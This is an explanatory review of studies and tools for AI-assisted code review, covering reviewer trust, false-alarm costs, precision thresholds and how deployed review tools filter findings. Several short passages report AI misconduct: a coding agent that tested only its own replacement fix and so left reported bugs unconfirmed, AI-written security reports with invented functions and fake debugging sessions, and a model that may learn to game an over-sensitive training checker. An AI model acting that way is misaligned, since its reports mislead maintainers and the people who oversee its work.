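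Explanations might help people judge an AI's suggestions. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants nine real pull requests, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. Every participant worked under three conditions: with the recommendation alone, with review comments added, and with highlighted code and detailed explanations as well. Participants trusted the fullest version most, rating their trust at 3.99 out of 5. But they agreed with the AI most often, 89% of the time, when they saw comments without the detailed explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that a fuller explanation may lead people to question the recommendation more. That would help people filter recommendations if they mostly questioned bad ones, but we can't tell from an agreement rate whether they did.

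Participants took longest with the full explanations, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. When they saw only the AI's recommendation, they often followed it but never said that agreeing with the AI was a reason for their decision. Reviewers who are asked how much a critic influenced them may therefore understate its influence.

### Professional reviewers who start from an AI review

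Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared assisted and unaided reviewers more directly. They recruited 29 developers who had an average of 11 years' programming experience, all but one of whom were working professionally. The developers reviewed whole programs of 75 to 528 lines that required no specialist knowledge, such as a stopwatch or a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 problems across twelve programs.

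The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In one, reviewers worked alone. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and could edit it freely. In the last, which simulated a future critic that misses nothing, they started from a review that correctly described every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told participants it was generated automatically.

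| Average per review, unless stated | Alone | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the starting review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Starting issues that the reviewer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Total time, mean (minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Total time, median (minutes) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
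| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

When people started from ChatGPT's review, they reported more issues but did not find more of the planted ones. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. In one case, ChatGPT said that a method was sound and might benefit from more comments. It missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

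Tufano and colleagues summarise this as reviewers finding more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. They counted the planted problems as high-severity, but only 22% of those in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs affected what the program did. Others included duplicated code or a slow way of joining text. The experiment therefore provides only limited evidence about bugs that take down a service.

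The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. In its statistical model, the odds of finding a planted problem were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to about double. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants and call for replications.

Assisted reviews took longer on average, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. Taken at face value, the averages imply that a reviewer using ChatGPT's review would complete 25% fewer reviews in the same working time, without finding more of the planted problems. Even reviewers who had the complete review took longer, spending an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote every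 comment themselves.

These reviewers deleted little from the reviews they were given. On average they kept 89% of ChatGPT's issues, although the averages of 7.1 kept out of 8.8 offered imply a pooled rate nearer 81%. Tufano and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers considered the issues valid, but a reviewer who doesn't check carefully will also keep most of them. Reviewers given the complete review kept essentially everything. They were right to do so because every comment was correct, but this also means that the condition cannot show whether they would have noticed a false one.

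*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI review agents, still cites this experiment as evidence against trusting model-written reviews too much, although the experiment's critic was GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt.

### Attention to flagged lines

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and unaided reviewers found about half of them. If reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review had kept the 42% and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only around 50%, which means they found about one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed. Some of those problems were probably harder for people too, so 71% is an optimistic target, but Tufano and colleagues think the starting review also changed where people searched.

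Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in every condition, but unaided reviewers differed more in which lines they commented on. Together, they commented on 484 different lines, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review and 407 for those who started from the complete review. On one number-conversion program, three unaided reviewers reported eight issues in places that neither of the other two mentioned, while three reviewers with ChatGPT's help reported three such issues.

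Part of this overlap arises because everybody assigned the same program in the same condition received the same starting review, so their final reviews were bound to look alike if they kept most of its comments. The number of issues people added is a better sign of a change in behaviour. Unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues each, while those with ChatGPT's review added about 4.7 of their own and those with the complete review about 5.6. People given a review kept searching, but they contributed fewer new issues. If a project asks two people to review a change in the hope that they will notice different things, it may get less from the second person when both start from the same AI review.

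Eye tracking can measure attention more directly than comments can. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a tracker recorded where participants looked as they read four Python files presented as pull requests.

In this experiment, the researchers labelled a few pieces of code as LLM-generated, although people had written all of it. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer but did not examine it more thoroughly, so more time spent on marked code does not necessarily mean more careful reading. The experiment did not include a critic, whose comments may have a different effect because they contain more information than a label.

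Comments from other people can also guide reviewers' attention, sometimes usefully. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without another reviewer's comments already visible. The comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, with 106 participants, Fregnan and colleagues found that people were more likely to spot a bug if the file containing it came first. Reviewers' attention is uneven even without AI, so a critic that points to the right lines could guide it better than file order does.

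Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before reading the automated review, though they accept that this won't save time. This order keeps the person's search independent, and the critic can then add what the person missed.

### Trials inside companies

Laboratory participants review unfamiliar code for a researcher, so companies' own trials are a useful comparison. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials at Meta of a tool that proposes code changes in response to human reviewers' comments. Reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers could see the proposals, and the team found that reviewers were checking the AI's code. The team then collapsed the proposals for reviewers but still showed them to the code's authors, and a second trial found no slowdown.

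A trial at the healthcare company TATA 1mg had a more favourable result. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an experiment with more than 200 engineers, the company's review tool significantly reduced review time, both per pull request and per line of code. Before the company introduced the tool, a pull request waited an average of 73 hours for a reviewer and then spent 82 hours in review. Most of those 82 hours must also have been waiting, since reading one change doesn't take that long. The tool comments as soon as an author opens a pull request, so it could shorten the process by prompting authors to fix routine problems early, even if reviewers read no faster.

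The company built the tool and sells it to others, which is a reason for some caution. Shorter reviews also don't establish a higher multiplier unless reviewers still catch as many bugs. But the trial suggests that a critic may save more time by helping authors before the review than by helping reviewers during it. Tufano and colleagues did not test this use, but they suggest it for future work.

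Reviewers' preferences may conflict with the laboratory evidence. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried two versions of an assistant. One presented a complete AI review at the start, and the other answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred to start with the AI review, which Tufano and colleagues advise against, though their preference depended on how well they knew the codebase and on the severity of the pull request.

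### Why the results differ

The quality of the critic probably explains most of the difference between the CriticGPT and ChatGPT experiments. If people mainly filter the critic's comments, a team should catch roughly what its critic catches. CriticGPT caught many more bugs than OpenAI's contractors did alone, so starting from its critiques helped them. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT found slightly fewer of the planted problems than unaided reviewers did, so its reviews could add little. The complete review listed every problem, and most of the people who received it found them all. On competition problems, the critic could not find the bugs, and people did no better with it than without it.

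By this reasoning, teams with current critics should catch far more. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that models accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs. On such programs, a model now comes close to producing the complete review that Tufano and colleagues had to write by hand. The remaining difference is that the models also rejected 14% to 16% of correct programs, depending on the prompt.

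These false rejections matter more when bugs are rare. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, a critic that rejects 99% of buggy programs and 16% of correct ones will reject about 10 buggy programs and 14 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections will be wrong. A person who accepts every rejection will catch nearly every bug but also send back about 14 correct programs. It is therefore important that people can recognize wrong rejections, and no experiment described here has measured how well they do so with a critic this good. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* suggests a timed study to weigh the benefit of explanations and suggested fixes against the time people take to check extra false alarms.

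The type of code also matters. OpenAI's contractors reviewed short answers, many with deliberately subtle bugs. Tufano and colleagues used small, complete programs with mostly structural problems, and experienced developers could review these fairly well alone. Neither experiment included changes to a large repository, where a bug may depend on code that the diff doesn't show.

The people in these two experiments also didn't know the code. This may have made the critic more useful to OpenAI's contractors, who sometimes lacked knowledge of the Python libraries involved. Someone who has maintained a project for years needs that help less and can contribute more themselves. Meta's trials involved engineers working on their own company's code, but they measured time, not how many bugs reviewers caught.

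*PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that coding agents found in real projects with bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. About 85% of the agents' findings appeared to be valid, but only about 7% matched a bug in the maintainers' record, so the agents and maintainers were largely finding different bugs. About 11% of the maintainers' bugs appeared only in a particular environment, compared with under 1% of the agents'. Most of the agents' bugs needed only a particular input to appear. A maintainer who searches independently, rather than only editing the critic's list, could therefore find bugs that the critic would miss.

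## What a false alarm costs the reviewer

Reviewers can't tell a false alarm from a real bug until they have checked it, so every finding takes some of their time. The OpenAI team that built the company's review tool has a rule for deciding when a finding is worth that time. The precision a tool needs under this rule depends mostly on how much harm a missed bug would do, while the number of bugs programmers write partly determines how precise the tool can be.

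### When a finding is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues wanted the expected benefit of seeing a finding to outweigh the expected cost of checking it and the damage if it is wrong. They give the value of a finding as

P(correct) × C<sub>saved</sub> − C<sub>human verification</sub> − P(incorrect) × C<sub>false alarm</sub>

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is true. Over many similar findings, it equals their precision. P(incorrect) is one minus P(correct). C<sub>saved</sub> is what the team avoids by learning about the bug now, such as a day of debugging or an outage. C<sub>human verification</sub> is the time someone spends working out whether the finding is true. No probability multiplies this term because the reviewer spends this time whether or not the finding is true.

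C<sub>false alarm</sub> covers any further damage from a wrong finding. The author may rewrite correct code, possibly adding a bug, or the reviewer may take the next comment less seriously. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, models suggested fixes for programs they had rejected. Of the 121 fixes to programs that were actually correct, 35 failed the tests or did not run.

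Suppose that a finding takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If a correct finding saves 60 minutes and the tool's precision is *p*, the value in minutes is 60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*), or 70*p* − 15. The same sum for less important findings gives very different results:

| Finding | Minutes saved if correct | Value in minutes | Worth showing when precision exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
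| Serious bug | 60 | 70*p* − 15 | 21% |
| Minor issue | 10 | 20*p* − 15 | 75% |
| Typo in a comment | 3 | 13*p* − 15 | never |

A tool that is right half the time should therefore report serious bugs but not minor issues. The typo isn't worth reporting even if the tool is always right, because checking it takes longer than the correction saves. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about typos in a personal research notebook. They let teams adjust how much their tool reports through instructions stored with the code, since the same finding may matter a lot in a payment system.

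The rule assumes that reviewers judge every finding correctly. In the assertion experiment described earlier, programmers recognised only 74% of the correct assertions. If reviewers recognised 74% of real bugs and dismissed the rest, a serious finding would save 44 minutes on average instead of 60, and the tool would need about 28% precision to break even.

### Why precision falls when bugs are rare

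Precision depends on the code as well as the tool. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious bug, and that the tool catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the clean changes (its false-alarm rate). It then flags 8 changes with bugs and 18 without, so its precision is 8/26, or 31%.

Now suppose that the authors get better and only 2 changes in 100 have a serious bug. The tool works exactly as before:

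| Per 100 changes | 10 have a serious bug | 2 have a serious bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy changes flagged | 8 | 1.6 |
| Clean changes flagged | 18 | 19.6 |
| Precision | 31% | 8% |
| Net minutes saved | 170 | −206 |

The last row uses the time figures from the serious-bug example and assumes one finding per flagged change. A tool that used to save the team almost three hours per 100 changes now loses it more than three. To break even while catching 80% of the bugs, the tool would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 6%. As authors introduce fewer bugs, a tool's precision falls unless its false-alarm rate falls too.

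Some authors also run a critic on their own code before asking for a review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 69% of respondents had used such a step or seen it used. If this step works, the changes that reach the reviewer contain fewer bugs, so a second critic will have lower precision on them than it would have had on the original code.

Current models do much better than the tool in this example, at least on short, self-contained functions. The six models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, which missed only about 1% of buggy programs, wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct ones when asked to explain and fix the faults they found. (The previous section's 14% to 16% came from labels that counted many faulty programs as correct.) At these rates, about 12% of rejections would be wrong if 30 of 100 programs had bugs, about 35% if 10 did, and about 74% if only 2 did.

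### Why it takes so long to check a finding

The five minutes in these examples may be too low. In a talk about OpenAI's tool, Maja Trębacz said that more than once she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered it was right only after "really going deep for one hour." The very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the tool's comments also found it hard to judge whether a comment was correct when they did not maintain the code.

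If a correct finding saves an hour and takes an hour to check, it isn't worth showing at any precision. Most comments don't take that long, and the rule depends only on the average checking time, but a few difficult findings can raise that average well above the time a typical comment takes.

Rejecting a finding is often harder than confirming one. A reviewer can confirm a bug with one input that makes the program fail, but to reject the finding they have to be fairly sure that no such input exists, or that the rest of the program never supplies it. For example, the weak critic's false alarm about `..` in the path check sounds plausible, and a reviewer can dismiss it only if they know, or look up, what `abspath` does.

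Researchers have the same trouble with benchmarks. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* began with programs that had passed an audit and should have been correct, but later checks found defects in 79 of them. One check of the programs that at least one model had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix found 39 new defects. In 29 of these cases, a model had already named the defect, so the benchmark had been counting a correct finding as a false alarm. Some defects were minor, though. In 22 of the 39 programs, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for the program to store.

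When Newman and colleagues asked developers about checking AI feedback, 89% said they checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant, and 28% said the feedback was difficult or time-consuming to verify at least half the time.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines how the advertising division of Tencent, a technology company, handles alarms from a static analysis tool, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it. Tencent estimates that a developer takes about ten minutes to inspect each alarm. If the developer decides that the alarm is false, a second person inspects it in case the first missed something, so false alarms take about twice as long to inspect as real bugs.

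The researchers' dataset contained 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms. At ten minutes per inspection, a reviewer would spend about 72 minutes checking alarms for every real bug. If the cases that the researchers had to leave out are included, more than 90% of the tool's alarms were false, and the time per real bug would rise to over three hours. These times are rough because the ten-minute estimate comes from interviews with only five people.

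Better explanations could shorten the check. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asking for an explanation and a fix produced about two more false alarms per 100 programs when 10 of them had bugs. But when a model correctly rejected a buggy program, other models judged that its explanation almost always identified the right defect, and its fix passed the tests 93% of the time. With the figures used above, the longer reviews would break even if they cut the average check from five minutes to about three.

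A fix that passes the tests doesn't prove that the original code had a bug, because the original may have passed them too. In the same study, one coding agent had permission to run programs while reviewing them. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and tested only the fix, which left the reported bug unconfirmed.

Security findings can take much longer to check, because someone has to decide whether an attacker could use the bug. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he says that assessing a report takes "hours to days per issue" and that the fix is usually quick after that. He also finds that higher-quality reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent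 function fairly quickly, but has to work through one that is technically correct and wrong only about the security consequences. As critics improve, there may be fewer false alarms, but each one may take longer to rule out.

### How false alarms wear down trust

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to get Google's programmers to use FindBugs, a static analysis tool for Java. In the last attempt, FindBugs posted its results as comments on code reviews, much as AI review tools do now. Google dropped the comments when it replaced its review system in 2011, for two main reasons. False alarms had made developers lose confidence in the tool, and developers could customise the results, so they did not all see the same ones.

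The researchers call a result an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, even if the bug was real. Google's book on software engineering explains that developers react to correct but unimportant warnings just as they do to false ones. A nitpick can therefore damage trust as much as a hallucinated bug.

Many FindBugs warnings were of this kind. During a company-wide effort in 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 of them and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 16%. Google now requires that developers see a real issue in at least 90% of the comments a check makes on code reviews. Sadowski admits to choosing this figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to satisfy developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

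A 90% requirement is far stricter than the 21% that the worked example gives for serious bugs. It would make sense if the typical finding saved only about seven minutes, but for a finding that saves an hour, each false alarm would have to waste about eight hours. No single false alarm wastes that much time directly, though one that led a whole team to ignore the tool might come close. Many of Google's checks concern style and simplification, so the low value of each finding probably explains much of the difference between the two percentages.

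Developers today describe the same reaction to noisy feedback. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* said when there are many false positives, "you miss the real issues because you start ignoring the feedback." An interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues said the first versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it." Another let an agent post comments by itself until colleagues complained. He now runs it privately and picks out the useful comments before anyone else sees them.

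These are individual accounts, and the survey in the same study is more encouraging. Of the respondents, 35% said that AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time, and 42% said that they were nitpicks that often. Yet only 4% said they mostly ignored the comments. People may be reluctant to admit ignoring them, or may check them less carefully than they think. But noisy feedback doesn't drive everyone away, and nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms it takes before people stop reading the comments.

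In the worst case, people close the reporting channel. The curl project used to pay people who reported real security flaws. Stenberg's slides describe AI-written reports with invented functions, crashes that never happened and made-up debugging sessions. According to the Linux news site LWN, curl ended the rewards in January 2026 because it received too many such reports. The maintainers had to do all the checking, even though each report took its sender almost no effort.

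Trębacz and colleagues expected developers to bypass a noisy tool, so they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision. They make this tradeoff only where people read the findings. For the automated checks OpenAI uses when training models to write code, they consider it acceptable to flag too much, because no reviewer has to read the results.

### When low precision is worth paying for

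A tool that is usually wrong can still be worth using if the consequences of missing a bug are serious enough. Suppose that a missed security flaw would take 100 hours of emergency work to fix, that checking a finding takes four hours, and that a false alarm wastes one more. The break-even precision is (4 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 5%, so a team could reject nineteen out of twenty findings and still roughly break even.

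*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) gives a small example of this. In May 2026, someone used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent several hours on these and agreed with one. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl already documented, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

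One in five is well above 5%, but the real vulnerability was of low severity and probably would not have taken up 100 hours of anyone's time. Considered alone, the checking may have taken more time than it saved. Stenberg still argues that a project which doesn't use AI analysers leaves attackers time to find the flaws first. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. The team cannot tell in advance which finding will be serious, so it has to judge the tools by their results over many findings.

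Before AI review, some programmers already put up with false alarms in order to catch bugs. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalled that when he was a student, researchers assumed nobody would use a tool with many false alarms. He had since seen groups of developers accept them. One very expensive tool missed obvious bugs and flagged good code, apparently at random, but developers still considered it worthwhile for the bugs it caught.

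Tencent's high false-alarm rate is also partly deliberate. Du and colleagues explain that company tools of this kind favour recall over precision to avoid missing potential bugs. By the estimates above, the checking is worthwhile if an average bug would take more than one to three hours to deal with later, which seems plausible for a large advertising system. The best language-model filter they tested removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, but it also discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs, depending on the model. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how long those bugs would have taken to deal with later.

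Someone still has to check the findings, but it need not be the maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, fewer than 5% became reports, though some of the others may have been duplicates or minor bugs. Few volunteer maintainers could have sorted through that many findings themselves.

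## How deployed review tools find and filter bugs

Few teams could sort thousands of raw findings by hand, so review tools do most of the sorting before anyone sees a comment. A typical tool runs several critics on a change, checks their findings and posts a short list. This checking matters at least as much as the search for bugs. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that when the internet infrastructure company's engineers simply gave a language model a diff and asked for bugs, they got vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

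### From trigger to posted comment

Suppose a programmer opens a pull request that adds the path check from the first section. The check wrongly lets users enter neighbouring directories such as `/safedir_private` and follow symbolic links.

An event on the code-hosting site starts the review. OpenAI's Codex reviewer starts when the author marks a draft as ready or when somebody writes `@codex review` in a comment. Anthropic lets teams choose whether its tool reviews a pull request once when it opens, after every push, or only on request. Reviewing every push catches mistakes in the author's corrections, but it can produce new comments on code that the tool had already passed. Cursor has added a setting to its review tool, Bugbot, that limits later reviews to the new code (Cursor, 2026).

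Next, the tool selects which files to review. Cloudflare's tool discards files that nobody reviews by hand, such as compressed scripts and automatically generated lists of library versions. It keeps database migrations even when they are labelled "generated", because they can change how a database is organised.

The size of the change then determines how many critics run. At Cloudflare, a change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general critic and a coordinator, a separate model that edits the results. A change gets the full set of specialists if it is longer than 100 lines or affects a file whose name suggests security. However, size is a poor guide to how much harm a change can do. The path check has two security bugs but is shorter than ten lines, so in a file called `utils.py` it would get the lightest review.

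In a full review, up to seven specialist critics check areas such as security, performance and documentation at the same time. Each can open other files and search the codebase. The security critic is instructed to report ways of escaping a directory and to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The first instruction should cover both bugs in the path check. Cloudflare's engineers concluded that telling a model what to ignore was the most valuable part of its instructions.

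Cloudflare's coordinator collects the specialists' findings and keeps one copy of any problem reported twice. It drops nitpicks and speculative claims, and can read the source code to check uncertain findings. It then rates each remaining problem as critical, warning or suggestion.

Finally, the tool posts the results as one structured comment. Cloudflare's tool can also approve a change or block it. A critical finding blocks the change, but a single warning on an otherwise clean change doesn't. A human reviewer can override a block by commenting "break glass", for instance to release an urgent fix.

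### Filtering by vote and by experiment

Running the same critic several times is another way to filter findings. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on Cursor's user forum, quotes the company's account of how Bugbot worked at launch. The tool read each change eight times, with the parts of the diff in a different random order each time. It grouped similar findings and discarded any that came up in only one pass. A separate validator model then looked for remaining false alarms.

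Some invented probabilities show what such a vote can do, assuming that the passes are independent:

| Finding | Chance that one pass reports it | Chance that any of eight passes reports it | Chance that at least two of eight report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious bug | 50% | over 99% | 96% |
| Subtle bug | 10% | 57% | 19% |
| False alarm from a random slip | 5% | 34% | 6% |
| False alarm from a shared misunderstanding | 50% | over 99% | 96% |

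Compared with posting everything, the vote removes most of the random false alarms and loses few obvious bugs. But it discards most of the subtle bugs the eight passes found, and it hardly affects false alarms the model raises repeatedly.

False alarms can survive extensive review. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

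A tool that can run code could settle the question about the path check in the same way, by creating a file in `/safedir_private`, calling the function and checking whether the file opens. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a more general filter for cases where a model rejects a program and proposes a fix. The filter runs the original and the fixed version on existing tests and on extra generated inputs. If both versions pass and behave identically, the filter accepts the original program despite the model's rejection. Running both versions avoids the mistake of the coding agent in the previous section, which usually tested only its own fix.

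However, the filter could throw out a real finding if the test inputs don't trigger the bug. For example, if none of the inputs included a symbolic link, a correct repair for links would appear to change nothing.

### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

Most earlier attempts at automatic review gave the model only the diff, sometimes with a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues found that this was the fastest method but often missed how a change interacted with the rest of the codebase. For example, a programmer might change a function to return nothing instead of an empty list. The diff looks harmless, but code in another file may loop over the result and crash.

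OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. The model then caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results again. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the resulting reviewer compares what a pull request is supposed to do with what the diff does, follows dependencies through the codebase, and runs the code and its tests.

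To evaluate GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for code review, OpenAI had experienced software engineers read review comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects and judge whether each comment was correct and important. GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the diff, made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

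This evaluation is more convincing than one with planted bugs and automatic scoring because it used real code and human judges. But judging comments can't reveal bugs that every version of the reviewer missed, so the evaluation is better evidence about precision than about recall.

Users can trade precision against recall by changing the reviewer's written instructions. Trębacz and colleagues tried guidelines that ranged from reporting only serious problems the model was sure about to reporting as much as it could. The stricter guidelines gave higher precision and lower recall. CriticGPT's researchers had made a similar trade by adjusting a number in its search procedure, but written instructions can also specify which kinds of problem matter. A better model can improve both precision and recall, as GPT-5.1-Codex did over GPT-5.

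On GitHub, the Codex reviewer posts only problems in its two most serious categories, P0 and P1. A team can change what falls into these categories through a file in its repository called `AGENTS.md`. In OpenAI's example, a team adds an instruction to treat typos in its documentation as P1. AgentPedia (2026) reports that since July 2026 Codex can also show the code's author which of the team's rules a comment is based on.

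### Why OpenAI uses a different checker in training

OpenAI also uses automated checks to score code while training models to write it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that using one checker for both training and deployed review, though simpler, risks failure at both.

Part of the reason is that a checker in training can have more information than a deployed one. OpenAI can give it extra details about the task, including what the code is for. A deployed reviewer has to work with ambiguous code, incomplete specifications and conventions that change over time. In the path check, a training checker might be given the rule that the task forbids following links out of `/safedir`. A deployed reviewer might have no information about whether an administrator put those links there on purpose, so a confident bug report could be wrong about what the team wants.

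False alarms also do less harm in training because nobody has to read them, but an over-sensitive checker can still do damage if the model learns to satisfy it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the model may start writing overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. For example, if the checker penalises every unguarded file access, the model might learn to wrap each one in needless error handling. People would then have more code to read, which would offset some of the effort saved by better checking.

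OpenAI therefore trains the human-facing reviewer as a separate task. It also monitors how well this reviewer grades code that Codex writes, which keeps the two tasks partly connected.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a slower and more expensive kind of review. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their findings against how the code behaves. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity, and posts comments on the relevant lines along with a summary. By default, it looks for bugs that would break a running system and leaves out formatting preferences and missing tests.

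Anthropic's tool also reports some bugs that the pull request did not introduce. On a change to encryption code in the storage system TrueNAS, it found an older mistake in adjacent code that erased stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. A person who read only the diff would have had little reason to look there. The tool labels these bugs as pre-existing so that authors can distinguish them from bugs introduced by the pull request.

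Larger or more complicated changes get more agents and a deeper reading. In Anthropic's own use, the tool reported issues in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues per pull request, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. That works out to more than one issue per 100 lines on the small changes but fewer than 0.75 on the large ones. The rate may be lower on large changes because they contain more routine code, or because the tool misses more in them even with extra agents.

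Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, although engineers may ignore an incorrect finding without marking it. None of these figures measures recall.

A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the review would pay for itself by saving 9 to 15 minutes of reading or by catching an occasional expensive bug. A team that reviews every push pays for each one, so a pull request with four reviewed pushes might cost about $80. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reports, without measurements, that some developers doubted whether the price and the delay would suit teams with many pull requests. The delay matters less where authors already wait hours for a colleague's review.

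Teams can adjust the reviews with a file called `REVIEW.md`. In its documentation, Anthropic suggests capping nitpicks or requiring the tool to cite a specific line of code for any claim about behaviour. It also suggests suppressing new nitpicks after the first review, so that a one-line correction doesn't lead to several more rounds about style.

The tool's result appears on GitHub as a neutral check, so it doesn't block a pull request. A team can write its own automation to block changes with serious findings. The tool also never approves a pull request. Anthropic leaves that to human reviewers, whose reviews the findings can improve.

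### Whether checking costs less than writing

Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code can take much less computing than writing it. A model may have to explore many designs to write a correct change, but may need only one well-chosen test, such as a request for `/safedir_private/passwords.txt`, to show that a change is wrong. If checking took as much computing as writing, reviewing every change would roughly double the computing used.

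OpenAI tested this by limiting the reviewer's inference budget, the amount of computing it could use on each review. The researchers started with human-verified comments that an earlier review model had made on OpenAI's own code, then measured how many of the same issues GPT-5.1-Codex found at different budgets.

The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. A larger token budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. At low budgets, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

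The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the saving seems to come from the task itself. But Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test covered only known bugs. If the reviewer used its extra time to find something new, the test could not show whether the finding was correct.

Measuring recall only against bugs that an earlier reviewer found could hide much of the benefit of a larger computing budget. Suppose some code contains 100 serious bugs, and the earlier reviewer found the 50 easiest. With a small budget, the new reviewer finds 45 of those and 5 of the others. Its measured recall is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but its true recall is 50%. With a large budget, it finds the same 45 and 25 of the others, which raises true recall to 70% but leaves measured recall at 90%. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that a model can use little computing to find the kinds of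 bug that reviewers already find, but weaker evidence that extra computing adds little recall.

Easy checking also helps people reject bad changes more than it helps them approve good ones, because a reviewer needs only one file to prove the path check unsafe but can't prove it safe with any single file.

### How current tools score

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared review tools by what developers did after reading the tools' comments. The AI company Martian built and funded the benchmark. Two of its authors work for Greptile and Augment, which sell review tools that the benchmark evaluates, so it is independent only in the sense that no review vendor runs it.

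The benchmark collects merged pull requests from public GitHub repositories every day. A language model lists a tool's suggestions and the issues the developer then addressed, and matches the two lists. A suggestion counts as correct if it matches an issue the developer addressed. Precision is the share of suggestions that are correct, and recall is the share of addressed issues that the tool raised.

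Suppose a tool reports the neighbouring-directory bug in the path check and the author fixes it. The author also adds a log message at a colleague's request. The tool's precision is one out of one and its recall is one out of two. Nobody notices the symbolic link, so it affects neither score, even though it is a serious bug.

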